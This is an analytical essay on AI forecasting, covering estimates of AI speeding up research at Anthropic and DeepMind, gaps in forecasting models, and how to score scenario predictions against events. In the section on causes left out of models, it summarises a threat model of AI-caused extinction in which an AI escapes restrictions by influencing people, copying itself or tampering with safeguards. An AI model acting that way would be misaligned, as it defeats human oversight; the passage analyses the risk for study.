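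The group responded by keeping only the model runs that matched the new figure. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027, and it was later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Simpler methods mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them extended recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and reached the milestone by the end of 2027. Much of the change in the forecast therefore comes from the current pace and doesn't require the loop to get any stronger.

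Filtering works well if the model contains the true explanation and only its settings were wrong, but it is risky if the speed-up came from something outside the model. The surviving runs must produce a speed-up of 1.7, and they usually do so through better research taste, which in the typical run matches that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Those runs then predict rapid progress. If Anthropic's speed-up had another cause, the filter would have selected runs for a skill that Anthropic's models don't have. Lifland and colleagues examined both the settings and the structure of their model to find out why it had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

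### Does AI speed up AI research?

METR's estimate is very imprecise. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Across that range, if AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase over the old pace, the speed-up due to AI would be a factor of 1.1 to 2.5.

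Including models from all developers reduces the 1.9 to 1.4, and the speed-up from AI to about 1.3. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

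Anthropic's own account was more cautious. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts the company's public statement in August that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version of the same report. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, though it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

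By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors.

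These two statements can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company needs more and more research effort to keep its index rising steadily, and AI could be supplying that extra effort. In that case, the index would have risen more slowly without AI, but no chart can show that. The October report is the better source on whether progress has departed from its trend because it contains measurements, though it can't cover the weeks after it appeared. Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, gave no figure for the size of the effect, and has an obvious interest in presenting his company as at the forefront.

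*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises the strongest objection to the 1.7 figure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

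Tadepalli also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put the speed-up of their own work as high as 12-fold. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply, in the same model, that Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of the team's compute, to keep frontier AI instead of an older model. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 in the researchers' own work and 1.10 to 1.12 in overall progress, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If this effect multiplies with the 1.24 from experimental compute, the total is just under 1.4. That would account for METR's estimate from all developers, but not for the 1.9 from Anthropic's scores alone.

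His argument about compute has a complication, which he partly supplies himself. He expects Anthropic to have bought more experimental compute *because* AI made its researchers more productive. In that case the compute is a mediator, and some of its effect belongs to AI after all:

AI uplift → more experimental compute → faster progress

The right division of credit depends on how much Anthropic would have spent on experiments if AI had been less useful, so it can't be determined from the model's inputs. Outsiders don't know that amount, and the company may have redacted it.

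Measurements from inside companies also cast doubt on an older input. The original AI Futures Model relied on METR's *time horizons*, which measure the difficulty of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times (about five doublings) as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By August, the AI Futures Project already no longer relied mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

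AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, and a figure between 1.1 and 1.7 seems easier to defend than 1.7 itself. A planner could run the model at both ends of that range and see whether any decision changes.

### Causes outside the model

A sensitivity analysis can only rank the inputs a model has. A cause the modeller left out never varies, so its index is zero however much it matters in the world. The AI Futures Project lists several such causes for its August model. The project assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms and that nobody would hold AI back on purpose, and it left out the automation of hardware research. Brendan Halstead added that alignment could become a bottleneck if companies couldn't trust AI systems with work those systems were technically able to do.

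The forecasters adjust for these gaps by judgement. The August model gave a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which Halstead lowered to 60 percent. Eli Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. Such adjustments are sensible, but no sensitivity analysis can determine how large they should be. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models, in addition to publishing sensitivity analyses.

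A planner can check whether a model contains what a particular argument needs. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) illustrate this in *Extinction Risks from AI* with a rocket pointed at the Moon. Someone argues that the rocket will miss because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. To evaluate this argument, a model has to include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement and the rocket's travel time. The model can be inaccurate in other ways and still be informative, but it is useless for this purpose if its Moon is stationary. A model that includes all of these inputs can still be inadequate if it lacks the Moon's diameter, which is needed to tell a near miss from a landing.

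Kovarik and colleagues apply the method to the claim that almost any goal, if a powerful enough AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true. The argument for it runs roughly as follows: people can't specify their values perfectly, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take resources from its surroundings, humans depend on those surroundings, and restrictions on the AI will fail. Each step sets a condition for the model:

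- Harm to people has to emerge from what happens in the model. If the AI simply chooses between an action called "help" and one called "harm", the model is uninformative.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI needs at least one realistic way round its restrictions, such as influencing people, copying itself, tampering with the safeguards or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

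The modeller must also have made a real attempt to represent the world accurately.

The AI Futures Model doesn't meet these conditions and wasn't designed to. It has no parameter for AI systems' goals, so varying its inputs can't show whether faster research makes misalignment more likely. Gan's model assumes a link between capability and danger, so its results aren't evidence for that link. They can still help a regulator who accepts the link decide where safety compute should come from.

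Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with everything on their list would be too complicated to analyse formally. For a rigorous result, experts would have to find the AI's best strategy and prove that it was close to optimal, which they can do for some versions of poker but not for the real world. A real risk could therefore be undetectable with current scientific methods. This limit applies to formal proofs, and they accept that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments. More modest claims also need much simpler models. To test whether a chip shortage would delay automated AI R&D, a model needs a chip supply that can fall, progress that depends on compute, and ways for developers to get round the shortage, such as better algorithms or fewer chips for customers.

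## Checking the links against events

A simulation model can contain everything an argument needs and still be wrong about the world, so planners also have to compare their links with what happens. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against results every day, but scenario planners see only one history, in which most of the events in their scenarios never occur.

### Branches that never happen

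Many links are conditional claims, such as "if China blockades Taiwan, compute growth will slow". Nobody can score that claim unless a blockade happens. Suppose a planner has ten such claims, each starting from a different event with a 10 percent chance of happening by 2030. (The Forecasting Research Institute accepted events this unlikely for its conditional trees.) If the events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and the chance that exactly one happens is 39 percent. The planner therefore has about a three in four chance of being able to score at most one of the ten claims. If some of the events share a cause, they tend to happen together or not at all, which makes it more likely that none happens.

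Even when the event happens, the planner may learn little, because nobody can observe the same years without it. In the three-fork tree, a chip disruption lowered the chance of automated AI R&D from 60 to 30 percent. Suppose a disruption happens and automated R&D does not arrive. Given the disruption, that outcome had a 70 percent chance if the link is real and a 40 percent chance if disruptions make no difference. A planner who thought the link was 50 percent likely to be real should now think it is 64 percent likely.

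The British scenarios are especially hard to score, partly because they leave out British policy. The Government Office for Science also says that the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and that the future will contain elements of each and could move from one to another. This means no single scenario can be judged the correct one in 2030.

A prediction can also be correct even though its causal story is wrong. Suppose a planner predicts that a serious accident will lead to regulation. The accident happens and a law follows, but only because an election brought in a government that had promised one. A simple tally would count this prediction as a success. The planner can catch the mistake by writing down the steps in between, such as public alarm and a new bill, and checking those too.

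### The Centre's parameters in December 2026

The Centre for Future Generations stopped adding material to its scenarios in April 2025. Twenty months later, its nine core parameters stand roughly as follows.

| Core parameter | State in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Probably yes | Companies sell agents that do long tasks, but the definition puts no number on "reliably" |
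| Automated AI R&D | Probably not yet | The central estimate of the speed-up is well below threefold |
| Guardrails against misuse | Unknown | No misuse on the defined scale has come to light, but the guardrails might still fail against a serious attempt |
| Scalable alignment | No | Nobody knows a method that meets the definition |
| Narrow US lead over China | Probably yes | Chinese models trail by months |
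| Clear front-runner | No | The leading American companies are very close |
| Powerful open-weight models | No, as defined | No known open-weight model used more than 10²⁷ operations in training |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Not established | The definition depends on what both governments intend |
| Multilateral AI safety agreement | No | Governments have agreed only on talks and declarations |

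The evidence on automated R&D comes mostly from one company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and AI accounts for only part of the increase. But the Centre's definition covers what AI agents could do, whether or not a company uses them that way. A measured threefold speed-up from AI would therefore show that the parameter is met, but a measured speed-up of 1.7 would not rule it out.

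The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the gap between the top American developers at zero to two months. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the American frontier. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted that open models would fade, and *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) marks that as the essay's clearest miss. Companies in both countries may have better models that they haven't released, so the true gap is uncertain, but a lead of more than a year looks unlikely.

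Government projects are harder to judge. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in November that the US Energy Department would build nine supercomputers at three national laboratories with leading technology companies. The largest, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips. This could count as a "far-reaching public-private partnership", one of the Centre's criteria for a big project, but the definition also requires that each government be trying to win a decisive strategic advantage. A supercomputer at a national laboratory has many uses, and governments, in China or anywhere else, seldom state such an aim in their public budgets.

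International talks on AI have grown but have not produced limits. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) describes a new United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a summit in Paris, and a summit in Delhi that led to the New Delhi Declaration. None of these binds twenty countries to restrict their most powerful models.

Two of the thirteen other published parameters have clearly resolved. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, which puts AI past the Centre's threshold of a billion, and the 2024 election is over. Neither result tests the Centre's reasoning much, since uptake on that scale fits all five scenarios.

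China has not cut off Taiwan's chips, and no AI system has undermined nuclear deterrence or gone from half-automated research to superintelligence in a month. Job losses remain far below the Centre's threshold of five percentage points. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that AI's effects were not yet visible in aggregate economic statistics. Outsiders cannot easily check some of the other links, because only the AI companies know how much useful training text they have made or how well they guard their models.

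The Centre also gave its definitions no deadlines. If governments sign a safety agreement, that parameter is settled as "yes", but it can never be settled as "no" because they could always sign one later. Adding "by 31 December 2030" to each definition would fix this.

### Testing one of the Centre's rules

When the Centre combined its parameters, it excluded every future with an escalating US–China rivalry but no automated AI R&D. Automated R&D has probably not arrived, so the rule implies that the rivalry has not escalated either. Events so far have been consistent with the rule, but only in the weak sense that nobody has shown that both governments are running projects of the kind the Centre defined.

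The Centre's reason for the rule, that AI would not be a high enough security priority without automated research, looks weaker. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent record of 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, shows that by April 2026 relations between the US Defense Department and AI companies were developing ahead of the scenario's schedule, while most of the scenario's capability predictions were running late. Defence officials apparently took a strong interest in AI even without automated research.

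The rule could also hold even if the reason for it is false. Suppose both governments launch big projects in 2027 and a company automates its research in 2028. In 2030, the grid would show "yes" for both parameters, which the rule allows, even though the rivalry came first. A version that could fail is "The two governments will not both launch such projects until a developer has measured a threefold speed-up from AI."

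### A threshold that models outgrew

The Centre for Future Generations set its threshold for powerful open-weight models at 10²⁷ operations, which made sense at the time. It took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, an estimate for xAI's Grok 3, as the largest training run of 2024, and assumed that the largest run would at first grow 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year, then more slowly. One year of 2.5-fold growth gives 1.15 × 10²⁷ operations. The threshold therefore described an open model about as large as the biggest closed model the Centre expected by the end of 2025.

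The frontier advanced without training runs of that size. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. According to Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An open-weight model could match those Claude models with a tenth of the compute set by the Centre's threshold, and the answer would still be recorded as "no".

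Progress in algorithms and data explains much of this. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of sixfold a year, a model that would have needed 10²⁷ operations in April 2025 needs only about 5 × 10²⁵ in December 2026. At the slower rate in Patel and Han's small experiments, 1.9-fold a year, it needs about 3.4 × 10²⁶. Either way, a fixed number of operations corresponds to a more capable model each year. A planner who applied the definition literally would conclude that powerful open-weight models don't exist yet and exclude scenarios that contain them.

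Raising or lowering the number would only postpone the problem. The Centre had two reasons for including the parameter, and they call for different measurements. The first is that open models could make it harder for any developer to get far ahead. This depends on the gap between open and closed models, which a planner could measure in months on a capability index. The second is that open models could make large-scale misuse more likely. This depends on what open models can do, however far ahead the closed models are, so the planner needs a test of dangerous abilities.

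The same figures are also relevant to the link from compute to capability. If the AI Futures Project's guess is right, the largest training run hardly grew for a year while scores on capability indices kept rising. This is evidence against a link from the size of the largest run to capability. It is much weaker evidence against a link from a company's total compute to capability, since developers were also using compute for reinforcement learning, experiments and longer answers.

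### Right events, wrong causes

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story with a chapter for each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for the first three years. Nineteen were fully correct, nine were ambiguous or partly correct, and seven were wrong. The fully correct share fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 50 percent for 2023 and 44 percent for 2024. Technical predictions seemed to do better than social ones.

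This is an impressive record for a story that Kokotajlo never expected to come true in every detail. However, the grader spent only about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who now works with Kokotajlo. The grader considered a prediction that hype would begin to fade in 2024 one of the worst, but a reader in the comments thought it was exactly right.

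A count of correct events also leaves out the causes. Kokotajlo discussed some of the causes with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and his answers let a reader grade the events and the causes separately.

| Prediction | Event | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| By 2025, AI agents use computers and work for long periods | Correct | Wrong: he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used maths, coding and web research |
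| Models write notes to themselves before they answer | Correct | Largely right: he saw this as the obvious next step after chatbots |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | Wrong | Untested: he expected new factories to ease it, but most of them ran late |
| By 2026, political groups have moved to separate versions of the internet | Mostly wrong | Wrong: he expected AI-driven censorship to push them apart, but the partial split that occurred, after Elon Musk bought Twitter, didn't need AI |

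Any tally would count Kokotajlo's prediction of AI agents as a success, yet he calls his explanation for it "totally wrong". That error matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. A government that believed his explanation and wanted to delay agents might have restricted training on games, and agents would have arrived anyway. The prediction about the chip shortage failed, but more factories might well have eased the shortage if they had opened on time, so the link behind that prediction remains untested.

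His later scenario contains many more numbers. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, they calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

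A pace below 100 percent does not refute the scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based *AI 2027* on the year they considered most likely for advanced AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. They should therefore have expected events to happen later than in the scenario more often than earlier.

The individual results are more useful for checking links. The scenario predicted that AI would reach 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents also overestimated progress on the benchmark and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, the latter by a factor of about two.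 Revenue therefore depended less on that benchmark than these forecasters seem to have assumed.

*AI 2027 Tracker* found a similar mismatch in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, about a year before the scenario's AI was due to have such abilities. The tracker concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. A simpler explanation is that coding benchmarks are a poor measure of how well a model can hack. Either way, planners should not wait for a benchmark score before preparing for the risk.

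The most important link in *AI 2027* is from automated research to faster AI progress. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated earlier than the scenario projected, but how much of the acceleration is due to AI is still disputed.

Overall percentages are weak evidence of who forecasts best. The tracker lists 27 of its 53 predictions, or 51 percent, as confirmed, ahead or on track. But nine were not yet testable and another 13 were only "emerging". Without those two groups, the figure is 87 percent. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 as hits, or 48 percent. This doesn't mean its forecasting is worse than Kokotajlo's, because the two sets of predictions cover different questions, and someone else could have scored higher by choosing easier ones.

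### RAND's criticisms

Sarma and colleagues think the whole field lacks a way to check its work. Forecasters can't build a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because it can happen only once. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

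Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments with questions that resolve within six to 24 months. In one such experiment, by Jacob Steinhardt, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. A planner could use results like these to decide whose judgement to trust on the next short question. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones.

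Independent testing is rare too. Single teams or individuals build most of the influential models, and few outsiders try to reproduce the results or look for coding errors. Conflicts of interest can also affect benchmarks. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own method is slightly at odds with this, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of their report, although people directed the work and checked the facts.

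Forecasts can also change what they predict, which would be a problem even with perfect independence. Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips became a target for the industry, and he later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of rapid AI progress can similarly attract the money that makes it come true. A forecast can also prevent what it describes. If a scenario about an arms race frightened two governments into an agreement, the race would not happen, and a simple tally would count the scenario as a failure even if all its links were right.

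The Centre's scenarios are open to this effect because the Centre briefs European officials on them. A planner in that position can add the publication to the causal graph, draw arrows to whoever might act on it, and record what they do. Links that readers can hardly affect, such as the one from training compute to capability, give a cleaner test.

### Deciding in advance what would count

In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), planners break an issue into drivers, attach observable signals to each driver, and ask forecasters about the signals. This tracks parameters well but doesn't test the links between them. Military spending on AI could rise and safety testing could fall, both as predicted, without either affecting the other. To test a link, planners need a sign that the cause has occurred, a sign of the effect, and a date by which the effect should appear.

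Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners revise any scenario in which advanced AI is a long way off. The first is AI systems completing multiweek software projects by themselves, and the second is AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Planners need more detail to use either one. For the first, they have to decide what success rate counts and whether the projects must be real work or can be benchmark tasks. The second depends even more on the measure. In October 2026, Google DeepMind was past 50 percent by the share of production code that AI writes, but at only about 12 percent by the share of code changes made without human help.

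They also advise against letting such events trigger a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of these led to a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when it is reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. A trigger works better as a commitment to reopen a question. When it fires, the planner must review the link and record the result, even if the link stays the same.

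For three of the links in this field, the entries might look like this. The thresholds are only illustrations.

| Link | Observable sign | Date | Rule for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute speeds up AI progress | The leading companies' total compute stops growing for a year | One year after the halt | Weaken the link if the best capability scores rise as fast as before |
| US–China rivalry escalates only after automated AI R&D | Both governments fund AI projects of over $10 billion | The day the second project starts | Delete the rule if no developer has yet measured a threefold speed-up |
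| A serious incident leads to a binding agreement | An AI accident does over $1 billion of damage | 18 months after each accident | Delete the arrow after four accidents without formal US–China talks |

The number four in the last row comes from a calculation in which the planner starts out 80 percent sure that the link is real. If it is real, talks would follow an accident 60 percent of the time, and if it isn't, they would still follow 20 percent of the time. An accident without talks is therefore half as likely if the link is real (40 percent) as if it isn't (80 percent), so each one halves the odds that the link is real. The planner's confidence falls from 80 percent to 67, 50, 33 and then 20. A planner who had decided to delete any arrow below 25 percent would delete this one after the fourth accident. The calculation treats the accidents as separate tests, which overstates the evidence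 if the same hostile government blocked the talks every time.

Writing the rule down first matters because a planner can always find an excuse afterwards, such as that the accident was too small or that the talks are about to start. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts, and *AI 2027 Tracker* does the same on a separate page for each prediction. If a link's cause has not occurred, a planner should mark the link "untested" rather than treat it as more credible because nothing has contradicted it. For example, the link from a Taiwan disruption to compute growth has had no test since 2025.

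Old versions need to stay available, with dates and reasons for each change. *AI Scenarios for Europe*, a 36-month outlook from the German appliedAI Institute, has sections on what triggers an update and how to number versions. Its web edition, *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), shows the dates of the last update and the last expert review. The AI Futures Project explains its changes in dated posts, such as an August 2026 post in which Lifland and colleagues moved away from time horizons. Anyone grading their earlier forecasts should still use time horizons.

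One of the group's mistakes shows why the old material is worth keeping. The graph of coding time horizons it published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that graph, but 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model itself. The group published both trajectories on one chart, so readers can see how much of the apparent miss came from the error in the graph.
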